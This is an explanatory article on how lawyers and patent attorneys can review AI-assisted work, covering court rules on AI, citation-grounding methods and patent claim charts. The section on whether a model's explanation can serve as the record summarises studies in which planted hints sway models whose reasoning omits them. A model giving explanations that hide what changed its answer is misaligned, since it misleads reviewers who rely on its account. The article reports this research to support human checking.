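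The guidelines on generative AI from epi, the institute to which all professional representatives before the EPO belong, set more detailed duties. Members must check the output for errors and omissions and can't use AI as an excuse for either. They should also find out each client's wishes before using AI. This is stricter than the ABA opinion, which makes consultation depend on the circumstances. Many clients are likely to answer with a general policy.

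In New South Wales, Australia, the Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23 requires an author who has used generative AI for written submissions to verify that the authorities cited exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. The author must check references to evidence in a similar way. The author may not rely solely on a generative AI tool for any of these checks, which would rule out Mitchell's method.

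### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Those listed in Annex III include systems intended to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The list also covers systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

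The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI tools intended to help a "judicial authority" research and apply the law. A tool that a law firm uses to draft client memos normally falls outside it. Classification depends more on the intended use than on the software, so the same research tool could become high-risk if its vendor offers it to judges as well as law firms. A tool that helps a judge of the Unified Patent Court decide whether a patent is valid would seem to qualify, but one that helps a patent attorney write a validity opinion would not. A patent office examiner isn't obviously a "judicial authority". The Act also exempts tools for some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk.

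Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can trace how it operated and spot risks. It does not specifically require a list of the authorities behind each legal conclusion. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output. A court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

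These duties were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a litigant can't invoke Article 14 against a court's research tool, though other procedural rights still apply. The delay doesn't affect ordinary private practice, where professional rules already make the lawyer responsible for checking.

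### Disclosure, certification or neither

Some courts want to know whether AI helped write a filing. Others want a promise that the citations are correct, and still others think the existing general duties are enough.

| Rule or proposal | Disclosure of AI use | Specific statement about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| US patent office | Only on request, or if material to patentability | None beyond 11.18 |
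| Federal Court of Canada, notice of 2024 | Yes, for AI-generated content | None |
| New South Wales, submissions | In effect, through the verification statement | Authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant |
| Florida, from June 2026 | No, and local courts may not require it | Authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| England, proposal of 2026 | Mainly for evidence | None for arguments by a named lawyer |

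Disclosure could help a busy judge or opponent decide which filing to check first, but only if the signer knows that AI was involved. Reason's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the Oregon lawyer's office had a policy against using AI for legal research, and that he blamed the false citations on an "unverified search engine" his staff had used. He might have disclosed only the outline for which he admitted using AI. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the lawyer denied using AI and later explained that he had copied the cases from another brief. A disclosure form would probably have missed both problems, and it would also flag a careful lawyer who had used AI and checked every line.

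Florida's judges had tried local rules of both kinds. In May 2026, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026) replaced these rules, which the court called a patchwork, with one sentence that applies to every filing. From 15 June, each signer represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This covers people without a lawyer, who account for most of the US entries in Charlotin's database. Courts can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal, after giving notice and a chance to respond.

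The new wording is stricter than it looks because the clause on authorities is unqualified, whereas Florida signers vouch for the grounds of a document only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief. On a literal reading, a signer who checked carefully but missed a false citation has made an incorrect representation. Judges can take that care into account, since sanctions are optional. It is also unclear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case with a correct reference that does not support the point. If it doesn't, the rule does not cover most of the errors in *Lexos*.

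The argument for doing neither is that lawyers already certify all this. The Fifth Circuit proposed an AI certificate in 2023 and dropped the idea the following year. England's Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), which covers only legal representatives, takes a middle course. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, arguments would need no declaration if they carry the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI.

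Whittaker's *Court documents and AI* quotes the Civil Justice Council, which draws the line at whether AI generated any of the evidence the court is asked to rely on. That seems sensible, because a judge can look up a doubtful case but can't tell from a polished witness statement which words the witness chose. The consultation closed in April 2026, and the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* page lists no final report, so these remain proposals.

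A certificate is most useful to someone who would otherwise forget to check. It is a poor substitute for discipline when a lawyer can no longer be trusted, because it relies on the signer's honesty. One of the lawyers whom the Ninth Circuit suspended argued that disclosure or verification requirements could address the risk he posed in immigration cases, but the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended him for six months in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026). He had also made false statements about his use of AI.

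## How should legal reasoning be laid out so that a reviewer can follow it?

A lawyer can check a legal conclusion more easily if the draft divides the question the way the law does. Most legal rules make a result depend on several requirements, and each requirement raises smaller questions that can be answered from a document in the file. For each smaller question, an AI-assisted draft should state the finding, quote the relevant passage with a pincite, explain how the passage supports the finding, and note any doubt about it. A reviewer can then reject one finding and see what else has to change.

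### Splitting the question into requirements

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that helps a Los Angeles court review uncontested debt claims. The assistant applies seven requirements, several with more than one part. The time limit, for example, requires that the creditor's complaint state the date of the last payment, that a sworn declaration support that date, and that the creditor have filed within four years of it. The requirement fails if any part fails.

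Lawyers drew up this list of questions with the court's judges and attorneys, so the model doesn't choose them. That works for a court with thousands of similar cases. For a one-off question, the model may have to propose the list, and it can leave out a requirement that the client fails to meet.

The researchers also had people answer the sub-questions by hand, with the option to mark an answer "unclear". People marked only 11 of 8,400 answers that way, although their conclusions on the time limit differed about 12% of the time. Evidently, people don't record much doubt just because a form allows it. Asking which fact or authority would change the finding may work better, for both people and models.

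### A café chain that wants to end its contract

Suppose a café chain in Arden, the fictional country from the earlier memo, wants to end its contract with a coffee roaster that delivers late. Clause 12 lets a party end the contract if the other party (a) commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of receiving notice, or (b) is insolvent. A model drafts the following analysis.

| Sub-question | Finding | Passage | Inference | Doubt |
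|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the roaster commit a material breach? | Yes | "Delivery by 7 a.m. each Monday" (contract, cl 4); "11 of 14 deliveries after 10 a.m." (delivery log, doc 5) | Most of the coffee missed the morning trade | The contract does not define "material" |
| 2. Did the roaster receive notice of the breach? | Yes | "You are in breach of clause 4" (email of 3 March, doc 8) | The email identified the breach | None |
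| 3. Did the breach continue for more than 30 days after that? | Yes | "7 April: arrived 10.40" (doc 5) | The 30 days ended on 2 April | The client kept the log |
| 4. Is the roaster insolvent? | Unclear | "In talks with its lenders" (trade newspaper, doc 11) | Solvent companies also renegotiate loans | The file contains no accounts |

Clause 12 combines the four findings like this:

right to end the contract = (1 AND 2 AND 3) OR 4

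AND requires every finding it joins to be "yes", while OR requires only one. Findings 1 to 3 are all "yes", so the draft concludes that the chain may end the contract whether or not the roaster is insolvent.

The reviewer then reads clause 19: "Notices sent by email are not valid." Finding 2 changes to "no", and part (a) of clause 12 fails even though findings 1 and 3 are still right. The result now depends on whether the roaster is insolvent, which is unclear, so the draft no longer supports ending the contract. If the chain had stopped buying coffee because of the draft, it might be in breach. The mistake is easy to fix at this stage, because the chain can send a new notice by courier and wait another 30 days. If the file had contained a court order declaring the roaster insolvent, the mistake about the email would not have changed the result.

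The reviewer can also use the formula to decide which findings to check. When findings are joined by AND, the reviewer has to check every one to confirm a "yes". If each of three findings has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%. One sound "no" is enough to confirm a "no". When findings are joined by OR, one sound "yes" is enough to confirm a "yes", but the reviewer has to check every alternative to confirm a "no".

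Row 2 wrongly treats two questions as one: whether the chain told the roaster about the breach, and whether the contract accepts notice in that form. Checking the row's findings would not reveal this error, because the email exists, is quoted accurately, and identifies the breach. A reviewer should therefore compare the list of sub-questions with the full text of the rule or contract before checking any of the findings.

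Some legal tests can't be expressed as conditions joined by AND and OR. A court may decide whether a breach is material by weighing its length, its cost and the chance of repair together, so that a strong showing on one factor makes up for a weak showing on another. The draft can still give each factor its own row, but it should state the weighing as a separate inference that the reviewer can disagree with.

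### Three ways to attach a source

A system can attach the passages in such a table during, after or before writing. When citing during writing, the model produces each sentence together with its reference. This takes a single pass, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that prompting a model to do it depends on how precisely the model follows the citation format. When citing afterwards, the model writes without references, and a second pass looks for sources that match the finished text. With the passage-first method, the system selects passages, and the model then writes its answer only from those.

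Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared adding citations during writing with adding them afterwards on four datasets, mostly using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two experts from a university library rated samples of the output. Every statement had adequate support in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of those with citations added during writing. Neither method was safe unchecked, since 37% and 41% of answers contained a citation that was invented or came from outside the reference collection.

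Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for most high-stakes work, but citing while writing for strict checks of individual claims. They base the exception on automatic scores that are hard to reconcile. On FEVER, a collection of short factual claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness and 27% for coverage. Correctness combines precision (the share of the system's citations that are right) with recall (the share of the right citations that the system finds). A correctness score of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, but the paper defines coverage in almost the same words as recall, so the human ratings are probably the safer guide.

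In legal work, citing afterwards is unlikely to turn up the case that contradicts a sentence, because the second pass looks for support for what the model has already written. These ratings don't measure that drawback. Sandeep Seth got his authorities in *Lexos* in much the same way, by asking ChatGPT for cases on his side.

Models also find the right document more easily than the right passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two small models to follow each statement with a document's name and a word-for-word quotation. On biomedical questions, one of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 58 out of 100 for documents and only 6 for passages. When the software forced every quotation to be exact by blocking any token that departed from the source, the passage score rose only to 17, since an exact quotation can still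 come from the wrong part of a document.

The models in that study also favored the documents that came first. On the biomedical questions, about 82% of the citations went to the first two of five documents. A reviewer of a memo would have trouble noticing this bias, because the finished text doesn't show the order in which the system loaded the documents. Larger models may do better on both counts.

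### Writing only from selected passages

The Los Angeles assistant uses the passage-first method. Applied to the café's question about notice, it would work as follows.

1. The system retrieves the pages most relevant to the sub-question, either four or ten of them depending on the requirement.
2. The model extracts the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
3. A program looks for each extract in the original document. For quotations it ignores spacing and tolerates small differences in wording. It then replaces the model's version with the text of the original.
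4. The program discards any extract it can't find.
5. The model receives the remaining extracts and writes a finding and an explanation that cites them.

The replacement in step 3 matters because a close match can have the opposite meaning. For example, the model might extract "Notices sent by email are valid" from clause 19, dropping the word "not". The two versions share six of seven words, an overlap of about 0.86. Yeginbergen and colleagues accept matches of 0.7 or higher in a similar repair step, so the false version would pass. Copying the original text back restores the "not" before the model writes its finding.

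The other steps can still lose evidence. If clause 19 isn't on any of the retrieved pages, the model writes about the notice without the clause's text. A poor scan may also prevent a genuine quotation from matching, and the model then writes as though the passage didn't exist. The reviewer should be able to see what the program discarded.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on question answering and on summaries of several documents, comparing it with a system that cites whole documents while writing. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) tested a more elaborate version on news. This version breaks every source into single statements, ties each one to an exact quotation, and merges statements from different sources that mean the same thing. Both studies timed people as they judged whether the cited text fully supported the output.

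| Test | How the system cited | Full support | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (Slobodkin and colleagues) | Whole documents, while writing | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| | Passages first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summaries (Slobodkin and colleagues) | Whole documents, while writing | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| | Passages first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| News summaries (Guan) | Whole passages, while writing | 68% | 31 seconds |
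| | Passages first, 2024 method | 82% | 14 seconds |
| | Passages first, merged statements | 89% | 9 seconds |

The passage-first method consistently improves speed, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. In the 2024 study that Worledge and colleagues cite as evidence that the method produces fewer unsupported claims, it did better on answers but worse on summaries. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence of the source or the one next to it. In a contract or a judgment, the next sentence may contain an exception to the rule, so a reviewer needs to see the text around each quotation.

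Part of the time saved comes from shorter citations. To isolate the effect of selecting sources first, Guan ran the same system but had it assign citations after writing. Citation precision fell only from 84% to 79%, but 11% of the sentences had no citation, which can't happen when the model writes from labeled passages. Guan concludes that selecting sources first guarantees a traceable source for every sentence but adds little accuracy. This is one preprint on English news, so the result may not carry over to case law, though it fits the mixed figures from 2024.

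A traceable source can also be the wrong one. Guan's list of remaining failures includes matching a quotation to a different occurrence of the same words. In a judgment, the same sentence might appear in the judge's summary of the losing side's argument and again in a dissent. The highlighted text would be genuine in both places, but neither passage would state the law.

### Can the model's own explanation serve as the record?

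Many models print their reasoning before an answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in test questions, such as an authority figure who favored one of the answers. The cues swayed the models, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

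Young ran a test of this kind on 12 newer models trained to reason at length. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with hints toward a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favored that answer and that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that model's reasoning had acknowledged the hint.

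Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% of hints from a professor, and 35.5% of hints about an earlier answer. A lawyer who tells a model which conclusion the senior partner favors is giving it a hint much like the professor's.

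These rates depend on the judging method. A second method, which used a keyword search and then other models as judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Young's hints were also more explicit than those in earlier work, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

Young also found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so the gap may instead exist because many of the final answers explained very little. Either way, a reviewer who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgments.

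Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint does not prove an explanation unfaithful. An explanation compresses a very large computation into a short text, so it may leave out the hint and still describe steps that mattered. To test this, they took explanations that the hint test had classed as unfaithful and replaced each with an ellipsis. In many of their settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so some of these explanations had contributed to the answer even though they omitted the hint.

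Their other argument uses repeated sampling. They had three small models produce 128 responses to each question and calculated

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen explanations mentions the hint. With the professor's hint and k = 16, the chance was almost 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with k as a sign that single explanations are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. Sampling more explanations hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or visual marks.

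This argument offers little reassurance to someone who reads only one explanation. If 20 of 128 explanations mention the hint, faithful@16 is about 0.95, but a single explanation has only a 16% chance of mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every explanation is faithful, and their results are compatible with Young's on the point that matters to a signatory, which is that an explanation can leave out something that changed the answer.

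A reviewer should therefore treat the explanation as an argument rather than as testimony, which has value because the witness knows what happened and is trying to report it. The reviewer can check against the documents whether the argument's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows.

A hint such as the senior partner's view can still affect which points the model includes. A reviewer can look for this by using the design of the hint experiments and running the question again without the partner's view, or with the opposite view. If the conclusion flips, the points that differ between the two drafts deserve a close reading. If it stays the same, that is mildly reassuring, but both drafts could omit the same point.

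### Checks that a program can run on the reasoning

A program can check some properties of an argument if the model writes it in a fixed format. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small model to write its reasoning as named steps, each with its inputs and outputs. The steps look like computer code but are never run. A separate program then audits them and can, for example, count the rules the model listed and confirm that it evaluated each one.

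The tasks were medical calculations based on patients' notes. Some used a formula, and others used a set of rules that each add points to a score, which is fairly close to a legal test with several requirements.

| Check | Answers that failed it | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Points from all the rules added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
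| Arithmetic in the formula correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

On the rule-based tasks, a failed check was a useful warning, but a pass was much less informative because more than half of the answers that passed were still wrong. These checks inspect the form of the reasoning, so they can't detect when the model has taken the wrong measurement from the patient's notes. The arithmetic check failed nearly half the time with no effect on accuracy, probably because it required an exact match while the scoring accepted any answer within a tolerance. A reviewer who had to follow up on each of these warnings would soon start ignoring them.

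Leng and colleagues also tried a statistical audit, which measures how typical a sequence of steps is for the task. On the rule-based tasks, using one version of the measure, their model was correct on 57% of the most typical third of its answers and 32% of the least typical third. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, less typical answers tended to be correct more often, but the relationship was not statistically significant. In legal work, an unusual line of reasoning may be the correct response to unusual facts, so this kind of audit seems better suited to deciding which analyses to read first than to rejecting any of them.

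A similar program could check that the café memo has a finding for each of the four sub-questions, that every quotation appears in the file, that 30 days from 3 March end on 2 April, and that the conclusion follows from the formula. The draft would pass all of these checks despite its mistake about the email.

### Assumptions, contrary authority and open questions

The café memo also rests on the assumptions, missing from its table, that the contract in the file is the current version, that the delivery log is accurate and that no Arden statute overrides clause 12. A good layout lists such assumptions beside the findings that depend on them. For instance, if the parties later amended clause 19 to allow notice by email, finding 2 becomes "yes" again and the chain can end the contract after all.

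A table with a column for supporting passages encourages the model to look for support, so it also needs a column for the best authority against each finding. Under the ABA opinion, lawyers must already look for controlling contrary authority before filing. An empty cell could mean that the model searched and found nothing or that it never searched, so each entry should also state where the model looked.

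Guan's results suggest that most disagreements between sources won't surface without a step dedicated to finding them. On 245 news stories with conflicting reports, a model that wrote a summary with citations revealed 18% of the conflicts, and the passage-first method of 2024 revealed 22%. Guan's system, which compares statements from different sources and flags contradictions, reached 61%. Conflicts between court decisions are probably harder to detect than conflicting casualty figures. Two courts can reach opposite results without contradicting each other if the facts differed, so the draft also has to show which facts made the difference.

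The analysis should also show which questions the file can't answer. The Los Angeles assistant offers only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and when researchers tested it, they counted unclear items as not satisfied so that a person would review doubtful cases. That is sensible for a court deciding whether a creditor has proved its case. In the café memo, it would change the answer on the roaster's insolvency from "unclear" to "no" and hide what may be the client's quickest way out. If the roaster's accounts show that it is insolvent, the chain can end the contract without waiting another 30 days.

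## How should a patent analysis be laid out?

The café analysis had to start by working out which questions clause 12 raised. That step is easier for a patent claim, because the question for every feature is whether a particular document or product has it. Analysts answer it in a claim chart, a table that sets each feature beside the passage that supposedly discloses it or the part of a product that supposedly embodies it. Before filling in the chart, the analyst has to settle the claim's text and dates and say how to read any disputed words. The legal conclusion comes last, and the rules for reaching it differ for novelty, obviousness and infringement.

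### Text, dates and disputed words

Suppose an inventor has applied for a patent on a vacuum cup. Claim 1 reads:

> A drinking cup comprising (a) a body with a vacuum between two walls, (b) a lid, (c) a temperature sensor in the lid and (d) a display on the lid.

The analyst should copy the claim from the official file and record which version it is. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) notes that European applicants typically amend a rejected claim at least once before grant. A chart of the claim as filed may therefore lack the feature that got the patent granted.

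*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains that the word "comprising" also determines how open the claim is. A cup with all four features and a handle still falls within a claim that uses "comprising", but a claim that uses "consisting of" would normally exclude it.

The inventor filed this application on 12 May 2025 and claimed priority from an earlier one filed on 14 May 2024. The earlier application describes the cup, the lid and the sensor, but not the display included in claim 1. Priority extends only to what the earlier application disclosed, so the relevant date for claim 1 is 12 May 2025, and a leaflet from September 2024 counts as prior art. If the earlier application had described the display, the relevant date would be 14 May 2024 and the leaflet would not be prior art.

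The closest document is a patent application by Berg, published in 2021. Berg's cup has a red light on the lid that comes on when the drink is too hot. Whether that light is "a display on the lid" depends on what "display" means. The analyst takes it to mean a screen that shows the temperature, because the inventor's description uses "display" for a screen with digits and "indicator" for the battery light. US examiners give claim words their broadest reasonable meaning, so an examiner might still count Berg's light as a display. The analysis should therefore give the result under both readings.

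### A genuine quotation and a wrong finding

A model compares claim 1 with Berg, using the narrower meaning of "display", and produces this chart.

| Feature | Passage in Berg | Model's finding |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Body with a vacuum between two walls | "two steel walls with a vacuum between them" (para 9) | Disclosed |
| (b) Lid | "a screw-on lid" (para 10) | Disclosed |
| (c) Temperature sensor in the lid | "a sensor in the lid measures the temperature" (para 12) | Disclosed |
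| (d) Display on the lid | "the temperature is shown to the user" (para 14) | Disclosed |

The model concludes that Berg anticipates the claim. All four quotations are genuine, but paragraph 14 reads in full: "The temperature is shown to the user on a paired phone." Berg's lid has no screen, so finding (d) is wrong, and so is the conclusion that depends on it.

A program that searches Berg for the quoted words will find them. The Los Angeles court assistant replaces the model's extract with the original text, but that safeguard would not help either, because the extract already matches. The reviewer needs to see the whole sentence and preferably the paragraph around it.

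A column for the inference would also expose the gap, because the model would have to explain how "shown to the user" discloses a display *on the lid*, and the quotation gives no location. Splitting row (d) into "a display" and "on the lid" would have a similar effect. But an analyst can split rows too finely. If "temperature sensor" and "lid" had separate rows, a cup with its sensor in the base would pass both.

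Citing a range of paragraphs for the whole claim, such as "Berg, paras 9–16", would have hidden the mistake. European search reports often cite prior art this way. Knappich and colleagues compared these reports with the examiners' more detailed written opinions on the same applications and found that only 19% of the passages cited in the reports also appeared in the opinions. Some of the reports' passages concerned other claims, and others were cited only because they fell within a range.

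Models also make the opposite mistake and mark a disclosed feature as absent. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four agent harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's steps and tool use. In one harness, on a task about a siphon, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly matched the two legs of a U-shaped part to the suction and outlet portions in the claim. In another, the same model recognized the legs but looked for a separate partition that the feature did not require, and marked the feature as absent. A reviewer should check a "disclosed" finding against the full source passage, and a "not disclosed" finding against the exact words of the claim as well.

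### Anticipation: one document for every feature

In logical notation, where D stands for a document and f for a feature, the single-document rule from the kettle example is:

anticipation: ∃D ∀f (D discloses f)

This reads "there is a document D such that, for every feature f, D discloses f". Reversing the order gives a much weaker statement:

∀f ∃D (D discloses f)

A chart that combines several documents can have a relevant passage for every feature without showing anticipation, which requires a single document to disclose them all. For example, a chart might cite Berg for features (a) to (c) and, for (d), the September 2024 leaflet, which advertises a baby bottle with "a small screen on the cap" that shows the temperature of the milk. Making a separate chart for each document prevents this mistake.

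Finding every claim element in one document may not be enough if the passages describe different things. If Berg had described a vacuum cup in paragraph 9 and an unrelated plastic mug with a lid sensor in paragraph 30, the chart would need another passage that puts the sensor in the vacuum cup. A chart should therefore label each passage with the version or drawing it describes.

With row (d) corrected, Berg lacks a display in the narrower sense of the word. The leaflet lacks the vacuum body, because its bottle has a single plastic wall. Neither document therefore anticipates claim 1 if "display" has that narrower meaning. If "display" includes a warning light, Berg anticipates the claim, because it also discloses the other three features.

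### Obviousness: a reason to combine

To show that the claim is obvious, the analyst must explain why a skilled designer would have put the bottle's screen on Berg's lid. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court accepted that the reason can come from market demand or common sense as well as from the documents, but it expected the analysis to be explicit. The leaflet's line "Read the temperature without your phone" gives a better reason than the fact that both documents concern drinks, which is hardly a reason.

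The European Patent Office normally uses the problem-solution approach. For the cup, it works like this.

1. The analyst picks the closest prior art, here Berg.
2. The chart identifies the difference, which is a display on the lid instead of on a phone.
3. The analyst states the technical effect of that difference. Someone without a phone can read the temperature.
4. From the effect, the analyst derives the objective technical problem: how to tell a user without a phone how hot the drink is.
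5. The last step asks whether a skilled person who started from Berg and faced this problem *would* have arrived at the claimed cup. That they could have done so is not enough.

The wording of the problem in step 4 can decide the answer in advance. If the analyst writes "how to fit a screen to the lid", the problem already contains the solution, and almost any document with a screen will make the claim look obvious.

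The analysis also has to cite evidence against the combination. Suppose Berg's paragraph 18 recommends keeping electronics in the lid to a minimum so that the lid can go in the dishwasher, while the leaflet tells parents to wash the cap by hand. An examiner could reasonably find that a designer would give up dishwasher cleaning to get a screen, or that a designer wouldn't. The chart can't settle that question even if every finding in it is right, so the signatory has to weigh paragraph 18 against the leaflet's reason to combine.

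Models seem to have particular trouble with steps 3 and 4. Hu and colleagues scored replies to patent examiners on criteria that largely follow the problem-solution approach. In the Claude Code harness (the software around the model), Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 100 for analyzing the closest document and the differences, but only 20 for connecting them to a technical effect and a problem. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 41 and 28 there. In the Hermes harness, it scored between 52 and 57 on all four criteria, so the weakness depends partly on the harness.

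### Infringement: the product takes the document's place

An infringement chart compares the claim with a product. The evidence consists of photographs, manuals, measurements and perhaps a dismantled sample, and each row should identify which version of the product its evidence comes from. A product must have every feature in the claim to infringe, so, as *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* notes, one missing feature is enough to show non-infringement.

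Suppose a rival sells a vacuum cup with a sensor in the lid and a ring of light on top that turns from blue to red as the drink gets hotter. If a display is a screen that shows the temperature, the rival's cup has none and does not literally infringe. If any visible signal counts, the ring is a display and the cup infringes, but Berg's red light is also a display, so Berg anticipates the claim. US courts give a claim the same meaning for validity and infringement, so the patent owner cannot use the wider reading to prove infringement and the narrower one to defend validity. If separate analysts draft the two charts, they need to share one list of definitions, or each chart may look sound while the two contradict each other.

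A US court can also find infringement without a literal match, under the doctrine of equivalents. The usual test is whether the product's part performs substantially the same function, in the same way, with the same result. A patent owner who narrowed the claim to get it granted may be unable to use the doctrine to cover what was given up. For example, if the inventor added "on the lid" to get past Berg, the owner will struggle to argue that a phone screen is equivalent. The analyst can learn about such a change only from the examination file, so the chart should cite the file as well as the patent.

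An unnecessary feature narrows a claim, as the sensor's position in the lid did in the kettle example. In an example from Hu and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 drafted a patent for a car that confirms the selected driving direction with a slight movement. The inventor's notes made an additional light or sound optional. In one harness, the model's main claim required a light or sound, so it did not cover the version that uses movement alone. Lawyers who compare a draft claim with the inventor's notes should therefore check, for each feature, whether the invention works without it.

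The claim charts in *PatentAgentBench* compare claims with documents, so they don't test whether a model can recognize a feature in a photograph or a manual. Its freedom-to-operate task comes closer. Hu and colleagues built 60 cases from court rulings, gave each system a description of a product that infringed, and asked it to find the patents. The best combinations of model and harness found every infringed patent and rated it high-risk in 55% of cases. In the OpenClaw harness, GPT-5.6-Sol retrieved 68% of the infringed patents on average but placed only 47% of the full set in the high-risk group. It left out nearly a third of the infringed patents it had found, and a reader of the final shortlist would not see the omission.

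### "Not found" is not "not disclosed"

The finding that Berg has no display on the lid concerns only one document, so a reviewer can confirm it by reading all of Berg, including the drawings. That takes a while, since the earlier documents in Knappich and colleagues' data average about 11,700 words. If the model only searched Berg for a few keywords and read three paragraphs, the chart should record that instead of "not disclosed".

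The statement that no earlier document shows such a cup is much harder to support, because nobody can read every document. The analyst can report only that a search found none, and a reviewer needs a record of the search to judge that result.

| Item | Entry for the cup |
|---|---|
| Databases | Two patent databases; no product catalogues |
| Query | (cup OR mug) AND lid AND display |
| Date of search | 3 June 2026 |
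| Publication dates covered | Up to 11 May 2025 |
| Languages | English |
| Results | 212 |
| Documents read | 60 abstracts, 9 full texts |

A reviewer can see several gaps in this search. The leaflet describes its product as a "bottle" with a "screen" on its "cap", which the query would miss, and the search did not cover leaflets anyway. It also left out patents available only in Chinese or Japanese. A reviewer given only the sentence "no relevant prior art was found" could not see any of these gaps.

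In one search that Hu and colleagues describe, the invention used radar to recognize faces, but Kimi K3 searched for hand gestures and found none of the five known patent families (groups of related filings for one invention). A reviewer who saw the queries could have noticed the mistake without knowing any of the missing documents. A long list of results is no substitute for showing the queries. For a folding scooter, one system returned 100 candidates, 15 of them rated high-risk, and missed the patent it should have found.

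Across 80 searches for prior art, the best combination found at least one known patent family 86% of the time, but on average it found only 42% of the families that examiners had cited. Suppose an attorney thinks there is an even chance that a document exists that would defeat the claim, and that the search would find it with probability 0.42. After an empty search, the chance that the document exists is

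(0.5 × 0.58) / (0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5) ≈ 0.37

The empty search has lowered the risk only from 50% to 37%. These figures are illustrative, since the documents that defeat a claim may be easier to find than average. The benchmark also handicapped the systems somewhat, because they could use only one commercial search service and were instructed to finish within 15 minutes. Hu and colleagues work for PatSnap, a company that sells patent search tools, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

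Logging a prior-art search is easy to automate, but a person still has to judge the results. *QuantumNovelty* (Kashani, 2026) describes a system that reviews quantum computing papers and patents and logs its prior-art search. When Kashani used it to find related work for the paper itself, it also returned articles on managing energy in buildings and defending power grids. Kashani does not claim that the system's judgments match those of human experts.

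### How well do models fill in the chart?

Knappich and colleagues built a dataset called FiNE-Patents to test the steps of a novelty analysis separately. It contains 3,658 first claims from 3,163 European applications, mostly in computing, speech technology and telecommunications. Half are original claims that an examiner rejected as not new, and half are amended claims that the office later granted. Each comes with the closest earlier document. For the rejected claims, the examiner had noted which passages disclose which features.

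The models had to find those passages, identify the new features and decide whether the claim as a whole was new. They did this either in a single step or feature by feature, combining the results in a final step. F1 in the table is a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

| Model and method | Passages for each feature, F1 | New features, F1 | Claims judged new | Correct verdicts |
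|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, single step | 14.7 | 38.6 | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, feature by feature | 14.9 | 53.7 | 88.5% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, single step | 19.2 | 44.7 | 50.8% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, feature by feature | 20.9 | 59.7 | 30.2% | 63.3% |

Analyzing claims feature by feature made both models much better at identifying what was new but worse at the verdict. With this method, the smaller model passed about 80% of the claims that examiners had rejected. One mistaken "not disclosed" is enough to make a claim look new, and the risk grows with each feature, as it did with each finding in the café memo. If the risk is 5% per feature, a claim with six features has about a 26% chance of containing at least one such mistake.

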